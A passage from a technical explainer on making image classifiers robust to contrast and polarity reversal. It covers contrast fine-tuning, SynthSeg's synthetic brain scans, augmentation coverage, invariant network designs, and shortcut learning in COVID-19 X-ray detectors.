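which leaves the image unchanged at c = 100 and turns it uniformly grey at c = 0. They then fine-tuned five of the networks for five passes, giving each training image a random contrast between 1% and 100%. These are the accuracies of three of them:

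| Network | 1% contrast | 5% | 15% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original | 0% | 7% | 40% | 69% | 74% |
| ResNet50, fine-tuned | 52% | 71% | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| InceptionV3, original | 0% | 49% | 74% | 77% | 77% |
| InceptionV3, fine-tuned | 60% | 75% | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| MobileNetV2, original | 0% | 5% | 38% | 68% | 71% |
| MobileNetV2, fine-tuned | 40% | 66% | 69% | 71% | 71% |

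None of the five networks lost accuracy at full contrast. Most of the improvement came in the first pass, and the fine-tuned weights correlated more than 99.9% with the original ones, so a very small change to the weights was enough. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner also trained three designs from scratch, keeping everything else equal. Training on varied contrast mattered far more than the design or the training algorithm.

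The benefit extended to some other lighting changes. Fine-tuning improved performance by up to about 20% on images lightened with a gamma below 1, but reduced it by at most about 2% on images darkened with a gamma above 1. Performance on blurred and noisy images stayed about the same.

Setting c to −100 in the contrast formula gives exactly 1 − x, so a reversed image has negative contrast. Every image in the fine-tuning data has positive contrast, because lowering contrast from 100% to 1% brings an image very close to uniform grey without crossing it. Lowering contrast and changing gamma both preserve the order of intensities, while reversal flips it, so transfer from contrast to gamma is no evidence that training on either would transfer to reversal.

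### Random intensities for every tissue

Reversing an image's intensities swaps the order of every pair, but real variation can swap only some pairs. For example, in T1 scans, a common type of brain magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), fluid is dark, grey matter is lighter and white matter is lightest. T2 scans have the opposite order. In FLAIR scans, which suppress the signal from fluid, fluid is dark but grey matter is lighter than white matter. Randomly reversing T1 scans would cover the order found in T2 scans but not the one in FLAIR scans.

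Billot, Greve and colleagues (2021), in *SynthSeg*, dealt with this by training a network entirely on synthetic scans. The network's task is segmentation, which means assigning each point of a three-dimensional scan to a brain structure. Their approach is a form of domain randomisation, which draws the appearance of synthetic inputs at random from a range meant to contain the real ones. Each training scan is made as follows:

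1. **Label map.** The program picks one of 1,020 maps of real brains. A map records which structure each point belongs to and contains no intensities.
2. **Deformation.** It rotates the map by up to 20 degrees about each axis, scales it by 0.8 to 1.2, shifts it and warps it smoothly, so that brain shapes vary.
3. **Intensities.** For each structure k, it draws a mean μ_k between 0 and 255 and a spread σ_k between 0 and 35. Each point in the structure then gets a random value from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation.
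4. **Bias field.** It multiplies the scan by a smooth random pattern, which imitates the gradual changes in brightness that scanners produce.
5. **Gamma.** It rescales the values to between 0 and 1 and raises them to a random positive power.
6. **Resolution.** It blurs the scan and removes detail to imitate slices between 1 and 9 mm apart, then resamples it to a 1 mm grid.

The network receives the finished scan and has to reproduce the deformed label map. Since the program made the scan from the map, the two match exactly.

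Step 3 supplies the missing brightness orders because it draws the tissues' means independently from the same range. For any two tissues, each is the lighter one in half the draws. Three tissues have six possible orders, each of which occurs in a sixth of the draws, and the T1, T2 and FLAIR orders are three of the six. The bias field changes too gradually to reverse the order of two tissues across a shared boundary, and gamma can't reverse the order of any.

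Ten structures have 3,628,800 possible orders, but training used only 300,000 scans, so it can't have covered most of them. The network has to learn features that work regardless of the order, such as the structures' shapes and relative positions.

Billot and colleagues measured accuracy with the Dice score, which compares the set of points A that the network assigns to a structure with the reference set B:

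Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. If both sets contain 100 points and share 88 of them, it is 0.88.

The table compares SynthSeg with several other methods by mean Dice score. One is a supervised network with the same design as SynthSeg, trained on real T1 scans. Test-time adaptation also trains on T1 scans, then adjusts a small part of the network to each new kind of scan without labels. SIFA, a domain adaptation method, trains on labelled T1 scans and unlabelled scans of the target type. SAMSEG, a Bayesian method, needs no training but fits a statistical model of tissue intensities to each scan, which takes about 15 minutes, compared with about ten seconds for SynthSeg.

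| Test scans | Supervised on T1 | Test-time adaptation | Domain adaptation | Bayesian | SynthSeg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, a collection also used in training | 0.91 | – | – | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| T1, seven other collections | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| T1, 15 people | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| T2, the same 15 people | – | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Proton density MRI, 8 people | – | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
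| FLAIR, 5 mm slices | – | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| CT, 3 mm slices, 6 people | – | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The supervised network scored highest on T1 scans from a familiar collection, but it could not segment the other types of scan at all. SynthSeg came within three points of it on those T1 scans and had the best or joint best score in every other test.

The T1 and T2 scans of the same 15 people give the clearest test of reversed tissue order, because the brains, resolution and reference labels are the same. SynthSeg lost only two points between them. Both scores may slightly overstate its accuracy, because Billot and colleagues used T2 scans of three other people from that collection when choosing their settings. That validation set contained no FLAIR, proton density or CT scans.

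The references are also imperfect. For most of the collections, including the T2 and CT scans, they came from running FreeSurfer, an established program, on T1 scans of the same people. FreeSurfer itself scores about 0.85 to 0.88, so Billot and colleagues treat all scores above 0.85 as equally good on these collections. The CT result is also a rough estimate because it comes from only six people. The comparison does seem fair to the rival methods, though. The researchers adjusted several of them, and adding SynthSeg's own augmentations to SIFA raised its validation score by 0.18.

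A check that doesn't depend on overlap scores supports the result. Billot and colleagues compared the volume of the hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, between 50 patients and 50 healthy people. The difference was 1.38 standard deviations when measured with FreeSurfer on high-quality T1 scans. On FLAIR scans with thick slices, it was 1.24 with SynthSeg and only 0.53 with SAMSEG.

SynthSeg is less reliable on ordinary hospital scans. In *Robust Segmentation of Brain MRI in the Wild with Hierarchical CNNs*, Billot, Magdamo and colleagues (2022) ran it on 500 varied scans from Massachusetts General Hospital and judged the results by eye. They found large errors in 82 scans (16%) and mild errors in 103 (21%). These were mostly due to noise and poor contrast between tissues, so randomising the order of intensities had not solved every problem of image quality. The researchers added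 one network to find four broad tissue classes, another to correct implausible shapes in that result, and a third to fill in the detailed structures. This raised the average score on the worst scans by 23.5 points.

### How wide should the range be?

Domain randomisation produces scans that no scanner would. To test whether training on them is wasteful, Billot and colleagues retrained SynthSeg with narrower randomisation ranges. Each row of the table gives the average change in Dice score, in hundredths, compared with the full version.

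| Change to the synthetic scans | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Means from 10 to 240, spreads from 1 to 25 | Almost none |
| Means from 50 to 200, spreads from 1 to 15 | −2.1 |
| Resolution matched to each target | −1.4 |
| Contrast and resolution matched to each target | −2.6 |
| No bias field | −3.7 |
| No deformation | −4.3 |

The range should therefore be a little wider than the real scans require, but its exact limits don't matter much. Surprisingly, separate networks, each trained on scans that imitated one target's contrast and resolution, did worse than a single network trained on the full range. Billot and colleagues suggest that wide randomisation makes the network less dependent on simplifications in the synthetic scans, such as normally distributed intensities. They also point to other studies, which found that unrealistic variation often helps networks generalise.

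The narrower version's 2.1-point loss does not come from missing brightness orders, because means drawn independently from 50 to 200 still put any two tissues in each order half the time. This version also lacks very dark and very light tissues, the strongest contrasts and the noisiest textures, and any of these could explain its lower score. Varying the means but always keeping the order found in T1 scans would have tested the importance of order more directly.

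Random intensities are easy to generate, but variation in anatomy needs another source, such as label maps from more varied people. When trained with a single label map, SynthSeg scored between 0.68 and 0.80 on six test collections, and on most of them the score stopped rising at five maps. Adding 1,000 automatically produced maps from more varied people still raised the score by about two points on collections of older and ill patients, and by 4.7 points among the 30 people with the most enlarged fluid spaces.

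### Preparing for variations nobody has listed

SynthSeg works because its developers could describe in advance how scans vary. When developers can't do this, they can train on a broad mixture of changes and hope that it covers the variations the network will meet. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes data augmentation as a dominant approach to making networks robust to image distortions. The results of Mintun and colleagues suggest that augmentation helps mainly with distortions similar to those in the mixture.

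In a simple demonstration, networks were trained on various image changes that did not include motion blur, then tested on blurred images. Training on geometric changes helped, but training on colour changes did not. The training procedure overlaid altered copies of each image, and slightly shifted copies look much like blur when overlaid. Leaving a distortion out of training therefore doesn't guarantee that it is new to the network.

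To measure similarity, they described each change t by its average effect on the features of a network trained on ordinary images:

f(t) = average over images of [features of t(x) − features of x]

The distance from an augmentation scheme to a distortion is then that of its nearest sample:

d = min_a ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖

where a runs over 100,000 alterations drawn from the scheme and c over random versions of the distortion. The minimum reflects the finding that one suitable alteration in a mixture can be enough. Mintun and colleagues trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine basic changes. For 12 of the 15 distortions in a standard test, a smaller distance went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6.

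The researchers then created a new test from distortions unlike those in the standard test, chosen so that an ordinary network had about the same error rate on both. The table gives error rates on ImageNet photographs.

| Training | Standard distortions | Dissimilar distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment (learned combinations of changes) | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
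| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian lost nearly all its advantage on the new distortions. DeepAugment, which uses a second network to produce alterations, and AugMix together kept more than half of their advantage. Several networks that were robust for other reasons did about as well on both tests, which is further evidence that the new distortions are not simply harder.

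A broad mixture is therefore useful, but it doesn't replace training on the specific variation when the developer knows what that is. The distance measure also doesn't reliably show whether a mixture covers a change of intensity. For brightness, its correlation with error was only 0.27. It also placed bright specks far from dark ones. Mintun and colleagues consider this a possible flaw, because the two distortions are conceptually similar and every scheme reduced errors on the dark specks. The paired test on reversed images takes minutes and measures the effect directly.

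### What it costs

Training on more variation can lower accuracy on the usual inputs. SynthSeg scored three points lower on familiar T1 scans than a network trained on real scans, but SynthSeg was trained on synthetic scans, so the added variation may not explain the whole drop. Varying contrast did not lower the accuracy of the five ImageNet networks. Small networks may have more trouble with reversed polarity, since Bergman's could not fit both polarities well.

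Larger networks can also lose accuracy if the changes don't suit the data. *Structure preserving adversarial generation of labeled training samples for single-cell segmentation* reports that a routine mixture of intensity changes and noise, used alone, made cell segmentation worse in most cases. Those intensity changes multiplied pixels by a positive factor and added a constant, so they could not have reversed the contrast to supply a missing polarity. Mintun and colleagues, however, found that adding dissimilar changes to a mixture usually did little harm as long as a suitable one remained. A sensible precaution is to add one kind of variation at a time and compare accuracy on unaltered held-out images before and after.

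Training time depends on how the developer adds the variation. Reversing an image takes one subtraction per pixel. Reversing images at random keeps each pass through the data the same length, while storing a reversed copy of every image doubles it. The network may still need more passes to learn both polarities. SynthSeg took about seven days to train on one graphics processor, but its users don't have to retrain it for a new type of scan, as they would with the supervised network and both adaptation methods.

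The most serious risk is that the change makes the label wrong. Reversal does this if the task depends on polarity, as with the sign lettering in the first section, but some medical cases are less obvious. On a head CT scan, fresh blood is lighter than the surrounding brain, while tissue damaged by a blocked artery becomes darker, so bleeding in a small patch of a reversed scan could look like a blocked artery. In a full reversed scan, the correct label could still be recovered because the skull would be dark instead of white.

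In segmentation, a training variation that changes an object's shape or position must also change the label map. SAMCell mirrored, rotated and rescaled the target along with the image, but left the target unchanged when it inverted the image's brightness. Mirroring a brain scan needs another step, because the left and right halves of most structures have different labels. SynthSeg averages its predictions for a scan and its mirror image after putting the left and right labels back on the correct sides. Sometimes updating the target is too slow to be practical. The cell-segmentation study described above trained Cellpose without elastic warping, because warping would have required recomputing Cellpose's targets before every training step.

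Altering training images in ways that real inputs never vary can lower a network's accuracy, even if every label stays correct. For example, nnU-Net, one of the methods compared with SynthSeg, normally flips training scans along any axis. When Billot and colleagues allowed only left–right flips, nnU-Net's validation score rose by 0.09. That is three times as much as SynthSeg's score fell on familiar scans when it was trained to handle all the other kinds.

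## Can the invariance be built into the network?

Reversing intensity is simple enough that a developer can guarantee the same answer for an image and its negative, whereas randomly reversing images during training only makes agreement likely. To guarantee it, the developer can average the network's predictions over the image and its negative, convert every input to a standard polarity, or use features that respond equally to both signs of contrast. The shared answer can still be wrong, and an invariant network cannot use polarity in tasks where the answer depends on it.

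### Averaging over both polarities

Let f(x) be the class probabilities that a network gives for an image x. The averaged classifier is

g(x) = ½[f(x) + f(1 − x)]

To check that it is invariant, replace x with the reversed image 1 − x:

g(1 − x) = ½[f(1 − x) + f(1 − (1 − x))] = ½[f(1 − x) + f(x)] = g(x)

The proof relies only on the fact that reversing an image twice restores it, so it holds for any network, however badly trained. The operator runs the network twice on each image and doesn't have to retrain it.

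The average can still be wrong. Suppose the correct class is A:

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Reversed image | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.475 | 0.525 |

The network alone classifies the original correctly, but the average gives B for both versions. With two classes, the average always matches the network's answer for the version it classifies more confidently. Averaging therefore works only if the network is less confident on the unfamiliar polarity, and it may not be. In the earlier brightness example, the network gave the correct class, 3, a probability of 88% for the original image and 0.005% for the image with reversed brightness. The average is 44%, so the answer becomes 8.

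The result also depends on whether the operator averages probabilities or the scores they are computed from. In the third section's networks without biases, reversal changes the sign of every score, so the scores for the original and reversed inputs average to zero for every class, which leaves no answer. Averaging the probabilities in that section's three-class example gives 44%, 19% and 37%, which keeps the original answer.

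There is evidence that averaging helps with other variations. In *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested it on images of objects that had been rotated and placed on new backgrounds. Averaging predictions over altered copies raised accuracy from 48.0% to 54.9% for a ResNet-50 and from 38.8% to 49.5% for a vision transformer. But *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* (2026) warns that averaging over every version of an input may include versions unlike the training data. For a network trained on one polarity, half of the versions averaged would be unlike its training data.

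A developer can avoid this problem by training the network with the averaging already in place. *Encoding Involutory Invariances in Neural Networks* (2021) does so inside the network, for any transformation that undoes itself. If pixels run from −1 to 1, so that reversal turns x into −x, the output is

Σᵢ wᵢ[hᵢ(x) + hᵢ(−x)] + 2b

where hᵢ is a feature in the last hidden layer, wᵢ its weight and b a bias. Swapping x and −x leaves each sum unchanged. Training now adjusts the features for both versions of every image, so the developer gets much of the benefit of random reversal together with the guarantee. The price is about twice the computation, in training as well as in use. The features must not all be odd functions, because then every sum would be zero.

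### Converting every input to a standard polarity

Researchers call this canonicalisation. For reversal, it takes three steps:

1. Make both versions of the input, x and 1 − x.
2. Give each a score E that is low for images typical of the training data.
3. Pass the version with the lower score to the network.

An image and its negative produce the same two candidates, so the method selects the same one for either input, and the result is invariant unless the two scores tie. Average brightness is a good enough score for MNIST, whose digits are light on black, but photographs need a more general one.

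Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, build such a score from two large pretrained models. The first part of the score uses CLIP and is low when the image strongly matches one of a list of classes. The second uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained to predict the noise in a noisy picture. The method adds noise to the candidate image and measures the error in the generator's prediction of that noise. This error tends to be small for images like those the generator was trained on.

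Choosing the lowest-scoring version improved CLIP's accuracy by an average of 4.1% when contrast changed and 9.9% when colour changed, with larger gains for extreme changes. Specialised methods for correcting lighting did better. Singhal and colleagues did not test reversal.

Lindner and colleagues compared about twenty scores on rotated, sheared and rescaled images. The best score differed between datasets, but it always measured the distance between an image's features and those of training images or class averages. Scores based on the network's own class outputs were less reliable. The same may hold for reversal, since a network can misclassify a negative with high confidence.

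Singhal and colleagues note that "*invariant* doesn't imply *correct*". Their method needs at least one version of the input to resemble the training data, the score to favour that version, and the network to work best on it. If the score favours the wrong polarity for some digit, the network always receives the unfamiliar version, even when the digit arrived in the usual polarity.

The cost of such mistakes is easy to estimate. Suppose the network is right on 99% of images in the usual polarity and 7% of negatives, as before, and the conversion picks the wrong version for a share e of images. Then

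accuracy with conversion = 0.99 − 0.92e

accuracy without conversion = 0.99 − 0.92π

where π is the share of inputs that arrive reversed. Conversion helps only if e is smaller than π. In one of Singhal and colleagues' experiments, the CLIP part of the score preferred the daytime version in 91% of 2,000 pairs of day and night street scenes. A polarity score that erred as often, in 9% of cases, would give an accuracy of 90.7%. If only 1% of inputs were reversed, leaving the images alone would give 98.1%.

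Lindner and colleagues also found that unnecessary conversion lowers accuracy on normal inputs, so they added a gate that converts an input only if its score is above a threshold. The gate preserved most of the accuracy on normal images, but it weakens the guarantee. If an image and its negative both score below the threshold, neither is converted, and the network may classify them differently.

Near-ties cause another problem. Suppose the rule is to replace any image whose average brightness is below 0.5 with its negative. An image with an average of 0.501 passes unchanged, but if noise lowers the average to 0.499, the network receives the negative. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) points out that methods like Singhal and colleagues' can switch abruptly in this way, and proposes a one-versus-all design that makes the classifier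 continuous.

Both problems shrink if the developer also applies the rule to the training images and trains the network on the result. The rule then doesn't have to find the "right" polarity, because if it turns a few light-on-dark digits into dark-on-light ones in use, it does the same in training, and the network has seen examples of both. The jump at the threshold remains, but it matters less when the network has learned from images on both sides of it.

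An operator who knows the polarity of a whole batch can change the network instead of the images. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks with A Mathematical Model* (2016) proves this for a version of LeNet-5 that subtracts the average brightness μ from its input before applying the filters. Pixels run from 0 to 255, so the reversed image is 255 − x and its average is 255 − μ. Subtracting that average gives −(x − μ), the negative of the usual input. If the operator also flips the sign of every first-layer filter, the two minus signs cancel and the later layers receive exactly what they would have received for the original image. The modified network reads reversed digits as well as the original network reads ordinary ones, with no retraining. It would fail on ordinary digits, so it suits a scanner that always delivers negatives but not a mix of both.

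### Features that ignore the sign of contrast

The same calculation shows why normalising the brightness of each image can't solve the problem. Subtracting an image's average and dividing by its standard deviation removes any overall change of brightness or contrast, but reversing the image still flips the sign of every normalised pixel value, so something else has to remove the sign.

Taking the absolute value of filter responses builds in the invariance. If a filter's weights sum to zero, reversal changes its response from r to −r, but |r| stays the same. A network whose later layers receive only these absolute values is exactly invariant, apart from effects at the edge of the image. Le and Kayal's edge units, described in the third section, work this way, and Bergman's products of pixels are another example.

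Absolute values discard more than overall polarity, however. For example, the differences between neighbouring pixels are −0.4 and +0.4 for a thin dark stroke (0.5, 0.1, 0.5), and +0.4 and +0.4 for a gradual ramp (0.1, 0.5, 0.9). Their absolute values are identical, so these features can't distinguish the two patterns, even though reversing the polarity of the whole image would never turn one into the other. The product of the two differences does separate them, since it is −0.16 for the stroke in either polarity and +0.16 for the ramp. A further filter that compares the two outer pixels would also separate them. How much information is lost therefore depends on which filters the network has, and this loss may partly explain why Le and Kayal's networks were less accurate on ordinary photographs.

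### On-centre and off-centre pathways

The retina detects the two signs of contrast with two kinds of cell. On-centre cells respond to a light spot with darker surroundings, and off-centre cells to a dark spot with lighter surroundings. *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification* (Babaiee et al., 2021) added both to convolutional networks as filters that training does not change.

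The on-centre kernel is a narrow bell curve minus a wider one. At distance r from the centre, its weight has the form

K(r) = A × exp(−r² / 2γ²σ²) − B × exp(−r² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the width of the surround and γ, which is less than 1, makes the centre narrower. The constants A and B scale the kernel so that its positive weights sum to 1 and its negative weights to −1. The off-centre kernel is the opposite, −K. In a simplified 3 × 3 version, the centre would have a weight of 1 and each of its eight neighbours −1/8. A white pixel on black would then give an on-centre response of 1 and an off-centre response of −1, a black pixel on white would swap the two, and a uniform patch would give 0 for both.

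In the design for photographs, the network splits into two parallel branches for its third and fourth convolutional layers. Each branch has half the usual number of channels, so the number of trained weights stays the same. One branch also receives the on-centre response to the image, and the other also receives the off-centre response. The branches then rejoin.

For digits, Babaiee and colleagues used a simpler arrangement, with 3 × 3 kernels and the sum of the two responses as the network's input. They trained it and a plain network on ordinary MNIST digits and tested both on negatives:

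| Network | Ordinary digits | Reversed digits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 99.1% | 29.0% |
| With on-centre and off-centre kernels | 99.1% | 93.9% |

This is a very large improvement for a change that needed no reversed training images and didn't lower accuracy on ordinary digits. But accuracy still fell by five points on reversed digits, so the network isn't fully invariant. The network presumably sets negative responses to zero before adding them, because the plain sum of two opposite responses would always be zero. The sum is then the absolute value |K · x|, which in theory is the same for a digit and its negative, so the remaining drop is a little surprising. The edge of the image may be the cause. Convolutional networks usually surround an image with zeros, which match the black border of an ordinary MNIST digit but create a dark frame around a reversed one. Surrounding the negatives with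 white would test this.

The two-branch design does not guarantee invariance even in theory. Reversing polarity swaps the signals that the two branches receive, and the branches have different weights after training. The layers before the split also process the original pixels. The pathways make it easier for a network to treat both polarities alike, but do not force it to. The retina also keeps the two signals separate, which preserves polarity for later use and is consistent with people's difficulty in recognising negatives of faces.

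The benefit on ordinary photographs seems to have a different source. Rovoletto's bachelor's thesis at the University of Padua, *Augmenting Convolutional Neural Networks with Kernels Inspired by the Early Visual System* (2022), repeated an experiment by Babaiee and colleagues on 100 ImageNet classes. The pathways raised accuracy from 41.7% to 45.6%, close to the original gain. Sending the on-centre response to both branches gave 45.5%, so the off-centre kernel contributed nothing measurable. Rovoletto did not test reversed images, where the off-centre kernel should in theory matter most.

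### Colour invariants cover a different variation

Some features are invariant to lighting but not to polarity. *Addressing Illumination-Based Domain Shifts in Deep Learning* (Lengyel, 2019), a master's thesis from Delft, converted images to "colour invariants", quantities that should stay the same when the light changes. The simplest divides each colour by the total, as in R / (R + G + B). Doubling the light doubles every term and leaves the ratio unchanged. But a red pixel, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), has a red share of 0.8, while its negative, (0.2, 0.9, 0.9), has a red share of 0.1. Worse, every grey pixel has a share of one third, however light or dark it is, so a dark grey digit on light grey paper would disappear.

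Lengyel trained networks to label the parts of daytime street scenes, using a more robust invariant based on colour edges, and tested them on night scenes. The score is the percentage overlap between predicted and correct regions. Instance normalisation rescales the network's features using each image's own average and spread, while the more common batch normalisation uses averages from the training set.

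| Input | Day, batch | Night, batch | Day, instance | Night, instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary colours | 43.0 | 16.2 | 49.8 | 26.9 |
| Colour invariant | 40.7 | 21.7 | 41.2 | 22.2 |
| Both, averaging two networks | 55.9 | 24.8 | 63.4 | 30.8 |
| Ordinary colours, averaging two networks | 54.6 | 14.9 | 64.3 | 28.9 |

With batch normalisation, the invariant improved the night score and slightly lowered the day score. With instance normalisation, it did worse than ordinary colours in both conditions, so changing how the network normalises its features removed the need for the invariant. Averaging a network that uses the invariant with one that uses ordinary colours gave the best night score, 30.8. Averaging two ordinary-colour networks gave 28.9, so only about half of the gain over a single network comes from the invariant. The night test also has only 50 images.

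### When polarity carries the answer

An invariant network must give an image and its negative the same answer. If both can occur in use and their correct answers differ, the network gets at most one of them right. The extreme case is telling white lettering on signs from black. If every sign occurs equally often in both versions, an invariant network can be right at most half the time.

Ordinary networks can use intensity well when a task requires it. In *How Do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?*, Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy (2023) trained convolutional networks on 250,000 synthetic images, each with a grey circle on a black background scattered with small squares. The circle's intensity determined the class, in alternating bands. For example, intensities from 30 to 60 belonged to one class and those from 210 to 240 to another. The larger of two networks reached 98.2% accuracy and the smaller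 91.7%, compared with 35.3% for the best constant guess.

Reversing the intensities turns a circle of intensity 40 into one of 215, which would be in a different class. An invariant network could still solve this task in principle, because the original background is always black, so a white background marks a reversed image. If some original images had white backgrounds and the intensity bands still determined the class, a circle of 40 on black and a circle of 215 on white would be negatives of each other with different labels. An invariant network would give both the same output, so it would misclassify at least one.

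Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy mention medical scans as a practical case, citing work on lung cancers in computed tomography (CT). Some of these cancers appear as ground-glass opacities, hazy patches lighter than the healthy lung around them. Emphysema, in which the lung's air sacs break down, produces darker patches. In a small crop from a scan, the negative of one could resemble the other, so a network that ignored polarity in such crops would lose a useful clue.

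Converting scans to a standard polarity avoids this loss if the conversion uses information outside the image, such as the DICOM field. The network then receives every scan in the same polarity and can still use the difference between light and dark. The pixels alone aren't enough to convert a crop that looks plausible in either polarity.

Discarding absolute brightness may do little harm on everyday photographs. One of Rovoletto's networks received only a centre-surround response instead of the photograph. It scored 39.2%, compared with 41.7% for the standard network, though this was an average of only two runs and the designs differed in other ways.

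### Compared with augmentation

| Method | Data and training | Same answer for both polarities | Computing cost in use | Variations covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random reversal in training | Retraining on reversed copies | Likely | None | Any change the developer can simulate |
| Averaging predictions | None required | Guaranteed | Two runs per image | Listed changes with few versions |
| Standard polarity | None required, though some scores need stored training features | Guaranteed if the rule compares both versions and never ties | Two scores and one run | Listed changes that software can undo |
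| Absolute values of filters | Retraining on the original images | Guaranteed if no other signal enters, apart from edge effects | Little or none | Reversal of the image or of single edges |

A built-in guarantee has an advantage over augmentation because it applies equally to every class. Zhou and colleagues found that networks learn invariance less well for rare classes, whereas the proof that averaging produces invariance doesn't depend on the number of training examples.

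Handling reversal takes little computation because there are only two versions to consider. For continuous changes such as a shift of colour, Singhal and colleagues' method typically needs 50 to 100 evaluations per image, each involving large models. They suggest converting only the inputs that need it.

Augmentation covers a wider range of variations than built-in invariance does. Software would have to identify the tissue at each point before it could average over the possible brightness orders of brain tissues, and identifying tissues is the task SynthSeg performs. SynthSeg could randomise the tissues in training because it started from label maps. Features that ignore the sign of each edge might handle some scans with a different brightness order, but they would lose the weak edges between tissues of similar brightness, as any method would. All the built-in methods also need someone to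 specify the variation in advance, which Lindner and colleagues state as an assumption.

The methods can also be combined. In a preliminary test by Singhal and colleagues, a small network classified rotated CIFAR-10 photographs with 72% accuracy using augmentation alone, 72.1% using canonicalisation alone and 73.2% using both, though these differences are small and come from a single setting. For reversed intensity, a reasonable default is to convert images to a standard polarity when reliable metadata gives their original one, and otherwise to train with random reversal and average the predictions for each image and its reverse. Averaging is then much safer than in the example with classes A and B, because the network has learned from both versions.

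## What can be done when a variation is tied to the label?

When a variation is perfectly tied to the label, a developer has to add information, because nothing in the training set separates the right rule from the shortcut. The most reliable remedy is to add new examples that break the tie. If the data already contains a few, the developer can give them more weight in training. Some recent methods benefit from such examples even if nobody has labelled them, but they can't help if there are none.

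### Why the data can't choose the rule

In the tied set from the first section, every 3 is dark on light and every 8 is light on dark. The set has no light 3s and no dark 8s, so a rule based on shape and polarity can give either answer for each of them. Four rules therefore fit all 1,000 training images:

| Rule | Answer for a light 3 | Answer for a dark 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 3 | 8 |
| Polarity only | 8 | 3 |
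| Always 3, except for light 8s | 3 | 3 |
| Always 8, except for dark 3s | 8 | 8 |

All four have zero training error. Which one a network learns depends on its design and on how strongly each feature varies. Suppose a linear classifier receives a shape feature, which is +1 for a 3 and −1 for an 8, and a polarity feature, which is +3 for dark strokes and −3 for light ones. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the size of its feature. If both weights start at zero, the polarity weight is always three times the shape weight, so polarity contributes nine times as much to the score. With a shape weight of 1, a dark 8 scores −1 + 9 = 8, and the classifier labels it a 3 with high confidence.

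### COVID-19 detectors that recognised the source

Ties like this can arise when a developer collects the examples of each class from a different source. According to an article from the Allen School of computer science at the University of Washington (2021), X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce in 2020, which made shortcuts more likely. Several research groups combined a small collection of positive images with a large, older collection of negative ones. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks on data combined in this way to find out what the networks learned.

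DeGrave and colleagues built two datasets. Dataset I resembled those in the published work, with positive images taken mostly from figures in scientific papers. Dataset II was meant to be better because all its images came from one region of Spain. They trained a standard convolutional network on each dataset and tested it on new images from both. The AUROC figures are averages over five runs.

| Training data | Negative source | Positive source | AUROC, same dataset | AUROC, other dataset |
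|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | ChestX-ray14, 112,120 images | GitHub-COVID, 408 images | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | PadChest, 96,270 images | BIMCV-COVID-19+, 1,596 images | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Guessing scores 0.5, so the networks lost about half their advantage over guessing in one case and 60% in the other. The image source and the label are perfectly tied in Dataset II and nearly so in Dataset I, where 96 of the 408 GitHub-COVID images show patients without COVID-19. A rule that used only the source would still score above 0.999 on Dataset I, higher than the network did.

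Attribution maps often highlighted the laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the patient is which. Because these maps are weak evidence, the researchers also swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and measured the change in the network's log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of COVID-19 and the probability of no COVID-19. For the negative image, the log odds rose from −13.86 to −0.01, raising the predicted probability from about one in a million to 50%. For the positive image, they fell from 10.00 to 4.37, or from 99.995% to 98.7%. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the log odds by about 6.5.

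These edits show that the markers can matter a great deal, but each result comes from one or two images. A broader test used a second kind of network to redraw negative X-rays to look positive and vice versa. This network changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it also changed markers, annotations and the brightness of the borders. The classifiers usually gave the redrawn images the opposite diagnosis, and their AUROC fell from 0.99 to between 0.11 and 0.14.

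Simpler networks did not generalise better, and a difference in what the labels meant did not explain the drop in score. When DeGrave and colleagues counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had also seen signs of COVID-19, the score on the other dataset rose only from 0.70 to 0.74.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. They reason that half of it disappeared on external data, and that some of the rest could come from shortcuts that both datasets share, such as the patient's position. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much the shared shortcuts contributed. Their warning about external tests is still well founded, because a network can pass one by using a shortcut that also works at the new hospital.

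A variation that is only partly tied to the label can also inflate test scores. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) describes a network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia. Its AUROC was 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.805 and 0.733 when each system was tested separately. Ranking patients by their hospital system's pneumonia rate, without using the X-rays, gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined set.

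### Game-playing agents that ran past the coin

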